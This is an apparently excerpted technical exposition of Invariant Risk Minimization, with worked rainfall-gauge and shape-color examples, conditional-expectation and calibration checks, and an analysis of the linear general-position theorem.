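At (1, 0) the gradient is (0, −2s), so giving the gauge some weight would lower the risk in both environments. The program nevertheless excludes every rule that uses the gauge, because none has the right scale in both.

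The theorem also identifies the matrices Φ that can produce a given v. Φ must map all the gradients to zero, and every direction it maps to zero must be orthogonal to v. For v = (1, 0), the only representations left are multiples of X1. For v = (0, 0), the gradients are proportional to (1, 2), which leaves 2X1 − X2 and the constant.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, study a linear regression with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. The two environments' ellipses cross at four points: the invariant optimum, the zero predictor and two rules that use the spurious feature. One of these rules has a lower training risk than the invariant optimum, so the program with a linear classifier would select it. With more inputs, the ellipses become surfaces, and each additional environment typically removes one dimension from the feasible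 set if the environments differ enough (a condition called linear general position).

### The pair Φ and w is not unique

The program searches over pairs (Φ, w), but many pairs give the same predictor. For example, X1 with w = 1, 2X1 with w = 1/2 and X1/1000 with w = 1000 all give the rule Y = X1. More generally, applying any invertible map after Φ and its inverse before w leaves the predictor unchanged. Ahuja and colleagues therefore distinguish the set of feasible pairs from the smaller set of invariant predictors.

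This freedom makes it hard to measure how badly a representation fails. On X1 + X2, the best slopes in the two environments differ by 0.0058. On 1000(X1 + X2), they differ by 0.0000058, although the predictions are the same. Arjovsky and colleagues found the same problem with another measure, the amount by which w violates the equations for an optimal least-squares fit. Shrinking Φ and enlarging w to match can drive this amount toward zero.

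The remedy in *Invariant Risk Minimization* is to fix w and optimize only Φ. If w is fixed at (1, 0, …, 0), only the first component of Φ affects the prediction. For linear predictors, this loses no generality, because the proof of Theorem 4 writes every invariant v with a one-row Φ and w = 1. Φ can therefore be the entire predictor, and the only remaining condition is that multiplying it by 1 is optimal in every environment.

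### Choosing the function classes

The program does not specify which functions Φ and w may be. Ahuja and colleagues make the two function classes explicit and note that the set of feasible pairs depends on both. An analyst therefore has to choose the classes before determining whether a representation is invariant.

If the classifier class is too small, the objective can exclude the true cause. In the dialogue at the end of the 2019 paper, the target is Y = X², and X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. The covariance of X and X² is zero, so the only linear invariant rule is to predict zero, even though X is the sole cause of Y. Ahuja and colleagues give conditions under which the representation that keeps the parents of Y is feasible under squared loss: Y equals a function g of its parents plus independent noise with mean zero, and the classifier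 class contains g.

A small classifier class can also accept predictors that a larger class would reject, because w is compared with fewer alternatives. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with a binary label and two binary cues, here called shape and color. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training environments, and color disagrees 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. When w can be any function, the only invariant predictors are one that uses shape alone and one that always predicts zero. When w can only rescale its input, at least two more qualify, both mixing shape and color. One of these has the lowest training loss, so the program selects it. In an environment where color disagrees with the label 90% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the shape rule and 0.28 for ERM,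 which has no invariance constraint.

Allowing more functions for w fixes that example, because with squared loss an unrestricted classifier is optimal in every environment only if the mean of Y given Φ is the same in all of them. With a finite sample, however, an unrestricted w can memorize the data. Rainfall and gauge readings are real numbers, so no pair of readings is likely to occur twice. A classifier that memorizes the river level for each pair then has zero training risk in both catchments and satisfies the constraint. The class of functions allowed for w therefore has to contain the mechanism of Y but be too limited to memorize the data.

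Φ must be able to discard information. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if w comes from a sufficiently rich class, using the raw input as the representation recovers every invariant predictor that any invertible Φ could yield. Using the raw input makes computation easier, but it would fail in Example 1, where the best predictor from both inputs differs between the catchments. No invertible representation is feasible there, because none can remove the gauge.

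Logistic loss creates a smaller difficulty when Φ separates the two classes perfectly. The classifier can then always lower its risk by becoming more confident, so no w attains a minimum. Kamath and colleagues adjust the definition for such cases to require that, for every ε > 0, there is a single w whose risk is within ε of the infimum in every environment.

### Sampling error and the exact constraint

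The calculations so far use exact variances, but an analyst has only estimates. In Example 1, the slope of Y on X1 has a standard error of about 1/√n with n observations per environment, so an error of 0.01 is typical with ten thousand observations. That is larger than the gap of 0.0058 that makes X1 + X2 infeasible.

Suppose the only sampling error is a slight chance correlation between rainfall and the noise in the river, so that the slope of Y on X1 comes out as m₁ in the calm catchment and m₂ in the wild one. Repeating the earlier calculation, the best slopes on X1 + cX2 agree only if c = −1/2, which again predicts zero, or if

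(1 + c²/10)/m₁ = (1 + c²/20)/m₂.

Three things can happen:

- If m₁ = m₂, the solution is c = 0, and the program returns rainfall alone, as it should.
- If m₁ = 0.99 and m₂ = 1.01, the left side is larger than the right for every c. The only feasible linear predictor is zero.
- If m₁ = 1.01 and m₂ = 0.99, the solutions are c = 0.64 and c = −0.64. The program picks the first, which gives the rule 0.73X1 + 0.47X2, with a summed risk of about 10.

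The exact program finds the right answer only if two estimates are exactly equal, which has probability zero. Otherwise it returns either a useless predictor or one that depends on the gauge, and the direction of a small error determines which. This happens because the ellipses touch without crossing at (1, 0), so the slightest shift either separates them or makes them cross somewhere else.

Kamath and colleagues get a similar result with three environments. In their binary example, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every environment, while color disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact rates, the program finds the shape rule. When they change each rate by at most half a percentage point to imitate a finite sample, the version with a linear classifier returns the zero predictor. They consider it extremely likely that no invariant predictor remains when the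 program is applied directly to sampled data. The zero predictor remains in such cases only because a linear classifier can't add a constant. If it could, the best constant would be the sample mean of Y, which also differs between samples. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) warns that smaller samples also make it more likely to select a false invariant predictor that relies on features of the environment.

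One natural repair, suggested by Kamath and colleagues, is to require only that the risk of w in each environment be within a tolerance ε of the lowest risk any classifier achieves on Φ there. They leave open how to implement this in practice. A good ε is hard to find in Example 1. In the sample with slopes of 0.99 and 1.01, X1 is feasible only if ε is at least about 0.0014. But X1 + X2 is feasible from 0.0012, and its summed risk is about 6.7 instead of 30, so the relaxed program selects it over X1. At a tolerance of 0.009, the ERM rule is feasible too.

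More data allow a smaller tolerance, but any positive tolerance still permits some use of the gauge. With exact variances, the best slopes on X1 + 0.1X2 are 0.9828 and 0.9832, so even a tolerance of one millionth admits this combination. Its summed risk is 24.6, low enough that the program would select it over X1. Yet its worst-case risk is infinite, as it is for every linear rule that uses the gauge.

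*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) analyzes a related relaxation, which allows a slack of ε in the condition that the derivatives be zero. It shows that with a large enough sample, every candidate is correctly classified as feasible or infeasible under the relaxed condition. The sample size needed grows as 1/κ², where κ measures how close the nearest candidates lie to the boundary of the feasible set. Recovering the relaxed set is useful only if that set excludes the unwanted predictors, which it doesn't in Example 1.

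### Why practice uses a penalty instead

Even with unlimited data, the program is hard to solve when Φ is a neural network. Checking a single Φ requires training a classifier to its optimum in every environment, and improving Φ requires knowing how all those optima change with Φ. When the risk is convex in w, one can replace each inner minimization with the condition that the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero, as *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) does. This removes the nesting, but the feasible set can still be hard to search. In Example 1 it consists of two isolated rules, and the rule halfway between them, Y = 0.5X1, is infeasible, so an algorithm can't improve a feasible rule by small steps that keep it feasible. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore drop the exact constraint and add a penalty to the training risk, the squared derivative of each environment's risk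 with respect to a classifier fixed at 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that, for a convex inner problem, the two formulations coincide when the penalty weight is infinite. Applied papers still state the exact program and then train with the penalty, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does for text classification.

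## Checking a representation by comparing conditional expectations

For squared error and cross-entropy, an analyst can check a representation without training any classifiers, provided that w may be any function. Take all examples for which the representation gives the output h, and average Y over them, separately in each environment. Φ is feasible if and only if

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] in environment e = E[Y | Φ(X) = h] in environment e′

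for every pair of training environments and every h that both of them produce. Arjovsky and colleagues give this equivalence in a sentence, and Kamath and colleagues prove it in an appendix.

### Why equal means are enough

Write m_e(h) for the mean of Y given Φ(X) = h in environment e. With squared error, the risk splits into two parts:

R^e(w∘Φ) = E[(Y − m_e(Φ(X)))²] + E[(m_e(Φ(X)) − w(Φ(X)))²].

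The cross term is zero because, among examples with the same h, m_e(h) − w(h) is constant and Y − m_e(h) averages to zero. The first part is the variation in Y that remains once h is known, and no classifier on Φ can reduce it. The second part is the average squared distance between w and m_e. It is zero only if w(h) = m_e(h) for every h that occurs in e, so the best classifier in e is m_e.

If one w is best in both e and e′, it equals m_e on the outputs that occur in e and m_e′ on those that occur in e′, so the two means agree on every output that occurs in both. Conversely, if the means for every pair of environments agree on the outputs they share, we can define w(h) as the mean of Y given h in any environment where h occurs. The choice of environment doesn't affect w(h), so this w is best in every environment.

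When features are continuous, each value of h has probability zero, so the means may differ on a set of outputs that has probability zero in at least one of the two environments. Kamath and colleagues also point out that a restricted class of classifiers, as in some kernel methods, can contain functions arbitrarily close to m_e without containing m_e itself. The class then has no best classifier, and they suggest adding the missing limits to it.

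For cross-entropy, let Y be −1 or 1, let the classifier output a score t, and let p be the probability that Y = 1 at a given h. The expected loss at h is

p · log(1 + e^(−t)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^t).

Its derivative with respect to t is 1/(1 + e^(−t)) − p, which is zero at t = log(p/(1 − p)). Since the mean of Y is m = 2p − 1, this best score equals log((1 + m)/(1 − m)). Different means give different best scores, so the best scores agree between environments exactly when the means do.

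If p is 0 or 1, no finite score minimizes the expected loss. One can then either use the version of the constraint with a margin of ε, described in the last section, or let the classifier output a probability q, with 0 and 1 allowed. The expected loss is then the entropy of Y given h plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is the same split as for squared error. The divergence measures how far q is from p and is zero only at q = p, so the minimum always exists.

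### A check with two binary features

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two binary features, shape (X1) and color (X2). The label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. X1 differs from Y in 25% of examples in both environments, while X2 differs from Y in 10% of examples in the first environment and 20% in the second. Given Y, X1 and X2 are independent.

Among examples with X1 = 1, 75% have Y = 1 and 25% have Y = −1, so the mean of Y is 0.5 in both environments. Among examples with X2 = 1, the mean is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first environment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second. When both features equal 1, the two values of Y have weights 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 in the first environment, so the mean is 0.65/0.7 ≈ 0.929.

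| Representation | Output | Mean of Y, first environment | Mean of Y, second environment | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| X2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 1 and 1 | 0.929 | 0.846 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 1 and −1 | −0.5 | −0.143 | No |
| X1 × X2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Constant | any | 0 | 0 | Yes |

By symmetry, the outputs missing from the table give the same verdicts.

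There are four possible inputs, and a representation matters only through which of them it merges, so there are 15 groupings to check. Kamath and colleagues calculate the mean of Y for each group and find that only three representations keep these means the same in every environment: shape, the product of shape and color, and the constant. Color fails, as does the pair of shape and color. The product passes although it depends on color, because knowing only whether the two features agree doesn't help to predict Y. The product and the constant both give a prediction of zero, with a risk of 1 in each environment. Shape gives predictions of 0.5 or −0.5 and a risk of 0.75, so the program selects it.

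ERM predicts 0.889 when shape and color are both 1 and −0.308 when shape is 1 and color is −1, so its prediction always has the same sign as color. In an environment where color disagrees with Y 90% of the time, ERM gets the sign wrong 90% of the time, and its squared error is nearly twice that of always predicting zero.

Sample means almost never agree exactly, so the analyst has to test whether a gap is larger than sampling error would produce. With n examples per environment, the gap for X2 = 1 has a standard error of about √(2/n), so a few hundred examples per environment are enough to detect the difference between 0.8 and 0.6.

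When the output of Φ is continuous, one can group it into bins or draw a curve. Arjovsky and colleagues drew curves for networks trained on Colored MNIST, plotting the probability of the label against the network's output in each environment. The curves were closer together for the network trained with the IRM penalty than for the one trained with ERM. They still separated at extreme outputs, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect the small number of examples there is the reason.

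The check also extends the solution of Example 1. The example's variables are Gaussian with mean zero, so every conditional mean given a linear representation is linear. The mean river level given rainfall is X1 in both catchments, while given the gauge it is 0.952X2 in one and 0.976X2 in the other. The same linear representations are therefore feasible whether w is linear or can be any function.

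### Keeping, recoding and discarding information

Recoding h changes neither the groups of examples nor the result of the check, as long as different outputs stay different. Multiplying a representation by 1000 made the gap between its best slopes 1000 times smaller, but it doesn't change the conditional means.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves a similar result for a stricter condition, that the whole distribution of Y given Φ be the same in every environment. Whether this condition holds depends only on the information that Φ keeps. The paper adds that discarding information can create invariance or destroy it. Discarding color creates it in the two-feature example. In the rainfall example, recording only whether rainfall was above or below average destroys it. With Gaussian rainfall of variance s, the mean river level given above-average rain is √(2s/π), which is 2.52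 in the calm catchment and 3.57 in the wild one. So Φ passes the check if it records the amount of rainfall, but fails if it records only whether that amount was above or below average.

Even a constant representation can fail this check. It puts all examples into one group, so it passes only if the mean of Y is the same in every environment.

### Other losses compare other quantities

The equivalence requires a loss whose best prediction depends only on the conditional mean. According to *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026), the best prediction is the conditional mean under squared error, the probabilities of all classes under log loss (cross-entropy), and only the most probable class under 0–1 loss (one for a wrong guess, zero for a right one). With cross-entropy and three or more classes, every class probability therefore has to agree between environments.

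With 0–1 loss, color passes the invariance check. Given X2 = 1, the best guess is Y = 1 in both environments, although it is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The pair of features also passes, because the best guess from both is always the same as the best guess from color alone. The error rates of the color rule sum to 0.3, against 0.5 for the shape rule, so the program selects the color rule, which IRM is supposed to avoid. Color would fail only if it were wrong more than half the time in one of the training environments.

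With absolute error, the check compares conditional medians. The result is the same in Example 1, where the noise is symmetric, but it can differ when the noise is skewed. Suppose the river noise is exponential, shifted to have mean zero, with variance 10 in one catchment and 20 in the other. The median level is then X1 − 0.97 in the first and X1 − 1.37 in the second, so rainfall fails the check with absolute error even though it passes with squared error. A valid intervention must preserve the mean of Y given its parents but can change the median, so absolute error can reject the true cause.

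### What a linear classifier leaves unchecked

With squared error, a linear w is optimal in environment e when it satisfies the normal equations,

E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]w = E[Φ(X)Y].

The normal equations require the product of the prediction error and each component of Φ to average to zero over the whole environment. An unrestricted w has to make the error average to zero at every value h of Φ. This is much stricter, because under the normal equations errors at one value can cancel errors at another.

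This kind of cancellation explains the mixed predictor from the last section, which beat the shape rule in training when shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time and color disagreed 20% or 25% of the time, depending on the environment. When both features equal 1, it predicts 0.956, while the true means are 0.946 and 0.929. When shape is 1 and color is −1, it predicts 0.294, while the true means are 0.385 and 0.5. Comparing these conditional means shows that the predictor is too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second, in both environments. Rescaling it can't correct both errors, and the factor that balances them is exactly 1 in each environment.

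Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the representation that maps every input to zero passes the linear test on any data. If the average river level were 5 in one catchment and 8 in the other, the conditional means would differ, so this representation would fail the comparison of conditional expectations. If both averages were 5, it would pass, but with w(0) = 5, whereas a linear classifier would predict 0.

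In the earlier case of Y = X², the mean of Y given X = x is x² in every environment, so Φ(X) = X passes the comparison of conditional expectations, and an unrestricted w predicts Y perfectly. The linear test also accepts Φ(X) = X, but the best linear w always predicts zero.

A linear test can also reject a representation for which the conditional expectation of Y is the same in every environment. If Y = X³ and X is Gaussian with mean zero, the mean of Y given X is the same in every environment, but the best slope is three times the variance of X. At variances of 10 and 20, the slopes are 30 and 60. *GRIT* (2025) also gives an example in which the environments share the whole distribution of Y given the representation but have different best slopes.

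This last problem disappears if Φ can be any function, because Φ can then compute X³ itself. Kamath and colleagues prove that if Φ is unrestricted, every predictor that is invariant with an unrestricted w is also invariant with a linear one. However, the linear condition can still accept a representation whose conditional means differ between environments. The penalty used in practice tests only this condition, so a penalty of zero doesn't show that the conditional means agree.

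### Outputs that never coincide

The condition compares means only at outputs that both environments produce. If there are none, every representation of this kind passes.

Suppose the inputs include the station number of each of the two catchments, and Φ keeps every input. Then no output of Φ occurs at both stations, so w can apply each station's best rule at that station (for the first, 0.091 on rainfall and 0.909 on the gauge). The summed risk is 1.861, slightly below the 1.875 of ERM and the lowest that any predictor can reach. The program therefore selects this predictor, which relies on the gauge at both stations, and the constraint does not restrict what w does at a third station. An analyst should remove such identifiers before using the program.

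Removing them is harder with pictures, since the background can identify the place. Two camera sites may never produce the same picture, in which case the raw picture itself passes the check. In the dialogue of the 2019 paper, Irma suggests two remedies. One is to look for a Φ whose outputs overlap between environments. The paper adopts the other, which is to assume that w has a simple form, such as a linear one, so that its values on Φ's outputs in one environment determine its values on those in the other. This makes the constraint meaningful without overlap, but it introduces the gaps described above.

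Huh and Baidya also think that any guarantee requires substantial overlap between environments. Neither IRM nor their own method improved significantly on ERM on the camera-trap pictures from "Recognition in Terra Incognita", which lack this overlap. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski use barely overlapping environments to construct a counterexample in which a nonlinear representation does well in training but fails on new data.

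### Matching distributions instead of means

Other methods also look for "invariant" representations, but they hold a different quantity fixed. The table applies four invariance conditions to the features in Example 1 and the two-feature example.

| What must agree between environments | Rainfall | Gauge | Shape | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y given Φ | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
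| Distribution of Y given Φ | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Distribution of Φ | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Distribution of Φ given Y | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

One can also require the whole distribution of Y given Φ to be the same in every environment. Rainfall fails this condition because the river level varies around its mean with variance 10 in one catchment and 20 in the other. ICP reported no causes in this case. For a binary Y, the condition is equivalent to equal conditional means, since the mean determines the distribution.

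Domain adaptation methods, which transfer a predictor from one source of data to another, often use a representation Φ that has the same distribution in both. Color passes this test because half the examples have each color in both environments, although its relation to the label changes. In Example 1, the only linear representations that pass are constant, because the variance of every other linear combination of rainfall and the gauge increases with s.

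Arjovsky and colleagues give another case, in which Y = 1 for 50% of the examples in the source and 90% in the target. Suppose some feature identifies the label without error. The mean of Y given this feature is the same in both places, so the feature passes the IRM check. But the feature's own distribution differs, so a method that matches distributions has to reject it. With matched distributions, a classifier that is always right in the source predicts Y = 1 for half of the target too. Its accuracy in the target is at most 60%, which it reaches if all its positive predictions are right and so are its negative predictions for the 10% of examples with Y = −1. At worst its accuracy is 40%, so the upper bound of 20% that Arjovsky and colleagues give doesn't follow.

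**The distribution of Φ given Y.** This condition accepts the gauge in Example 1 and rejects rainfall, which reverses the earlier result. Given the river level, the gauge has the same distribution in every environment because its mechanism doesn't change. Rainfall given the river level has variance 5 in the calm catchment and 10 in the wild one. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for a discrete input that determines a binary label up to random flips. If only the distribution of the input changes, then for almost every pair of environments this condition rejects every useful representation, while the raw input passes the IRM check.

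In other problems, matching the distribution of Φ given Y is the better choice. If the animal causes the shape and the share of cows in the pictures rises from 50% to 90%, the distribution of shape given the label doesn't change. But the probability of a cow given a cow-like shape rises from 0.75 to 0.96, as calculated earlier, so shape fails the IRM check.

Huh and Baidya propose a weaker version, in which only the mean of the prediction given Y has to agree across environments. In practice, they require E[f(X)Y] to be the same in every environment. For a rule aX1 + bX2 in the two-feature example, this means 0.5a + 0.8b = 0.5a + 0.6b, so b = 0 and the rule ignores color. This condition is a single linear equation, while IRM's conditions for a linear w are quadratic. Huh and Baidya attribute IRM's failures to a term in those quadratic conditions, E[f(X)²], that changes between environments.

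The method requires the distribution of Y to be the same across environments. Example 1 violates this because the variance of the river level rises from 20 to 40. Given Y = y, the mean rainfall is y/2 and the mean gauge reading is y in both catchments, so every linear rule satisfies the condition on means, including the ERM rule. The practical version requires a = −2b, which excludes the rule Y = X1.

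One could require the joint distribution of Φ and Y to be the same in every environment, which would also keep the risk the same. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict, because no representation can satisfy it when the distribution of Y changes between environments. In Example 1, this requirement rules out even the constant representation.

### Calibration in every environment

A predictor is calibrated if, among the examples for which it predicts α, the mean of Y is α. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) uses calibration to test for invariance. Suppose that a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of illness, and that 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind the prediction are then related to illness differently in the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on a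 spurious correlation.

For squared error, with Φ and w unrestricted, the feasible predictors are exactly those calibrated in every training environment. If w∘Φ is feasible, the mean of Y at each value h of Φ(X) equals w(h) in every training environment, so the mean over all examples with the same prediction equals that prediction. Conversely, a predictor f that is calibrated in every training environment is feasible because we can take Φ = f and let w be the identity. IRM therefore finds the predictor with the lowest training risk among those calibrated in every training environment. The constraint still applies if w is moved into Φ, because the mean of Y at each prediction must still match between environments. This answers an objection considered in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, that the move would make the constraint empty.

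Wald and colleagues distinguish calibration from invariance of the output. A classifier that outputs 90% for one shape and 10% for the other, when the true probabilities are 75% and 25% in every environment, is overconfident but invariant. They prove that replacing each output with the mean of Y at that output, using the same replacement in all environments, calibrates any invariant binary classifier without increasing its squared error in any environment.

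Calibration has to hold in each environment separately. In the two-feature example, ERM is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data but not in either environment. When shape is 1 and color is −1, it gives Y = 1 a probability of 35%, while the true probability is 25% in the first environment and 43% in the second. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and true probabilities, is about 4 percentage points in each environment. A predictor that is calibrated in each of several environments is also calibrated in any mixture of them.

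The test fails to rule out the same bad predictors as the constraint. Always predicting the mean of Y is calibrated if the mean is the same in every environment, so the risk term is still necessary. The rule that looks up the station number is also calibrated at both stations. For linear predictors and Gaussian data, Wald and colleagues prove that calibration removes the spurious features if there are enough sufficiently different environments. For regression, they also require the predicted variance to be correct, which excludes rainfall in Example 1 because the river noise differs between the catchments.

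*CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) proposes a score for how far a representation Φ is from invariance. It takes the mean of Y given Φ in one environment, averages it over inputs reweighted to resemble another environment, and compares the result with the average of Y there. It then divides the squared differences by those for the raw input. An invariant representation scores zero, but so can one whose conditional means differ between environments, if the differences cancel in the average. In the two-feature example, positive and negative means cancel for shape, for color and for the raw input, so the score for either feature is zero divided by zero.

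## The linear theorem: how many environments, and why

A representation can satisfy the invariance constraint in every training environment and still fail in a new one. For linear problems, Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper gives conditions on the number of training environments and how they differ that guarantee that any predictor satisfying the constraint is the causal one.

Arjovsky and colleagues start from the theorem that ICP recovers the causes of Y when the data are Gaussian, come from a linear structural equation model and result from certain kinds of intervention. Theorem 9 requires none of these three assumptions and no causal graph, but it does require many environments. It is also stated slightly more strongly than its proof supports.

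### The setting

The theorem assumes that in every environment

Y = Z1·γ + ε and X = S(Z1, Z2).

Z1 consists of c variables that relate to Y through the same coefficients γ in every environment. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. Z2 consists of q further variables, which may correlate with Z1 and ε differently in each environment. Z2 therefore carries information about ε, and ERM will use it.

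The analyst sees neither Z1 nor Z2, only the d inputs in X, which a fixed matrix S produces by mixing Z1 and Z2. The mixing must be reversible for Z1, meaning that some matrix S̃ recovers Z1 from X.

In Example 1, Z1 is rainfall, Z2 is the gauge reading, γ is 1, ε is the noise in the river level, and S leaves the two variables as they are. Suppose the database stores only their sum, X1 + X2, and their difference, X1 − X2. Neither column is rainfall, so a search over subsets of columns, such as ICP's, can't isolate it. But adding the two columns and halving the result gives rainfall, so the theorem covers this case too.

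The predictor to find is v* = S̃ᵀγ, because v*·X = Z1·γ. For convenience, we call v* the causal predictor, although the theorem only requires Z1 to have a stable relation to Y.

### Linear general position

Write any other linear predictor as v = v* + x, so that x is its error in the coefficients. With squared loss, half the gradient of the risk at v in environment e is

q_e(x) = E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε],

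where both expectations are taken in e. A set of training environments is in linear general position of degree r if

- there are more than d − r + d/r of them, and
- for every non-zero x, the vectors q_e(x), one for each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

The gradients in the environments must point in sufficiently varied directions at every predictor except the causal one. Two random halves of one dataset have the same gradient at every predictor, so they count as one environment.

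In the theorem, the representation Φ is a d-by-d matrix of rank r, so it passes on r independent combinations of the inputs. If at least d − r + d/r training environments lie in linear general position of degree r, then w is optimal on Φ in all of them exactly when Φ elicits the invariant predictor Φᵀw in every environment in E_all.

The phrase "at least" conflicts with "more than" in the definition. When d/r is a whole number, the two differ by one environment. For example, when d = 2 and r = 1, "at least" requires three environments and "more than" requires four. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), keeps both wordings. The definition's wording should be followed because the proof relies on it.

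### The proof

The argument takes four steps.

1. A linear w is optimal on Φ in environment e exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, ΦE[XXᵀ]Φᵀw = ΦE[XY].
2. Put v = Φᵀw and Y = v*·X + ε into these equations and collect the terms. The result is Φ(E[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E[Xε]) = 0, which is Φq_e(x) = 0 with x = v − v*.
3. Φ therefore maps q_e(x) to zero in every training environment. The vectors that a d-by-d matrix of rank r maps to zero form its kernel, which has d − r dimensions.
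4. If x were not zero, the vectors q_e(x) would span more than d − r dimensions and could not all lie in the kernel. So x = 0 and v = v*.

The independence of Z1 and ε makes the causal predictor feasible, though these steps don't use it. With v*·X as the representation, the derivative of the risk with respect to w at w = 1 is proportional to γ·E[Z1ε], which is zero because Z1 and ε are independent and ε has mean zero. Without this assumption, the theorem could hold but be useless, because there might be no predictor that satisfies the constraint.

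The argument depends on the data only through E[XXᵀ] and E[Xε], so it doesn't matter whether the inputs in different environments overlap, whereas it does for an unrestricted classifier. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) uses this to construct training environments with inputs in a bounded range, from which IRM still recovers the right predictor for inputs far outside that range. Multiplying all the variables of an environment by a small constant also multiplies q_e(x) by a constant, so its direction doesn't change.

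### Where d/r comes from

General position is hard to check directly because it must hold for every x and depends on the unknown noise ε. But Theorem 10 shows that, with more than d − r + d/r environments and any fixed values of E[Xε], the condition fails only for a measure-zero set of choices of the matrices E[XXᵀ], one for each environment. Matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore satisfy it with probability one.

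The proof works by counting conditions and unknowns. Suppose m vectors in d dimensions span only k dimensions. The first k can be arbitrary. Each of the other m − k must lie in the space spanned by those k, which imposes d − k conditions on it, for a total of (m − k)(d − k) conditions.

General position fails at x if the vectors q_e(x) span d − r dimensions or fewer. The easiest way to fail is with k = d − r exactly, which takes

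r(m − d + r)

conditions. The d coordinates of x are the unknowns. If there are more conditions than unknowns, one expects no x to satisfy them all, and r(m − d + r) > d rearranges to m > d − r + d/r.

The number d − r + d/r has two parts. The vectors from d − r environments always fit into d − r dimensions, so these environments rule out no values of x. Each additional environment imposes r conditions on x, so d/r of them give d conditions, as many as x has coordinates. Isolated exceptions can remain when the conditions only equal the unknowns in number, so the definition requires more than d − r + d/r environments.

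Counting in this way can mislead if the conditions depend on one another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore show that, for a non-zero x, one can move each q_e(x) in any direction by changing E[XXᵀ] in that environment. They do this by constructing, for any target vector, a symmetric matrix that maps x to it. A result from differential topology, Thom's transversality theorem, then implies that the count is right for almost all matrices. (The published proof treats only k < d − r and leaves out k = d − r, but its inequality holds there as well.)

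| Inputs d | Rank r | d − r + d/r | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 100 | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 100 | 1 | 199 | 200 |

A higher-rank representation needs fewer environments because each environment imposes more constraints on the predictor. At rank r, the classifier has r coefficients and must satisfy r normal equations in every environment. At rank 1, only its scale has to be right. Arjovsky and colleagues find this relationship encouraging because a higher-rank representation also destroys less information.

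*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* uses the theorem at degree 1, the most expensive case, which always takes 2d environments.

### Four environments that satisfy the condition

With two inputs and r = 1, the vectors must span both dimensions at every non-zero x. The following four environments for the river achieve this. The river noise and the gauge noise each have variance 1 in all of them, and x = (t, u) stands for the rule (1 + t)X1 + uX2.

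| Environment | Variance of rainfall | Gauge | q_e(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | 1 | X2 = M | (t, u) |
| Normal | 1 | X2 = Y + M | (t + u, t + 3u − 1) |
| Crossed wires | 1 | X2 = −Y + M | (t − u, −t + 3u + 1) |
| Variable rain | 2 | X2 = Y + M | (2t + 2u, 2t + 4u − 1) |

When the gauge is disconnected, q_e(x) = x, so the condition can fail only where the other three vectors are multiples of x. For the normal gauge this means t² + 2tu − u² − t = 0, and for the crossed wires −t² + 2tu + u² + t = 0. Adding the two equations gives tu = 0, and the only non-zero solution is t = 1 and u = 0, which is the rule 2X1. There the vectors for the disconnected gauge, the normal gauge and the crossed wires all equal (1, 0), so these three environments are not in general position. The environment with more variable rain adds the vector (2, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0), so with all four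 environments the condition holds for every non-zero x.

The program itself doesn't need all four environments. The normal gauge and the crossed wires alone leave only two feasible predictors, Y = X1 and the constant zero. But if the training data come from the disconnected gauge and the normal gauge, the rule ½X1 + ½X2 is feasible too. Its risks are 1.5 and 0.5, the same sum as for Y = X1, so the objective doesn't separate them.

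### Example 1 fails the condition

The original Example 1 has environments that differ only in s, the variance of both the rainfall and the river noise. At x = (t, 0), which stands for the rule (1 + t)X1, the vectors are

q_e(x) = s(t, t − 1).

Changing s changes the length of this vector but not its direction. The vectors therefore span only one dimension, however many values s takes, so general position of degree 1 never holds.

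Theorem 10 doesn't prevent this, because it lets the matrices E[XXᵀ] vary freely, while Example 1 varies a single number. A set of measure zero can still contain every environment that a particular kind of intervention produces. Collecting more river data under calmer or wilder weather will add environments but never satisfy the condition.

But as calculated earlier, two values of s are enough for the program to select Y = X1. So general position is sufficient for the program to succeed, but not necessary.

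If the environments in Example 1 were in general position of degree 1, every feasible Φ of rank 1 would give the causal predictor. They are not, and 2X1 − X2 is feasible and has rank 1 but gives the zero predictor.

At degree 2, the two environments do satisfy the condition. The count requires more than one environment, and the vectors must span more than zero dimensions, so they must not all vanish at the same x. Each vector vanishes at its environment's own regression on both inputs, which differs between s = 10 and s = 20. But a Φ of rank 2 maps only the zero vector to zero, so the causal predictor is feasible on it only if E[Xε] = 0, whereas here E[Xε] = (0, s). No Φ of rank 2 is feasible with any w, so the theorem holds vacuously at degree 2.

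### A smaller number is enough

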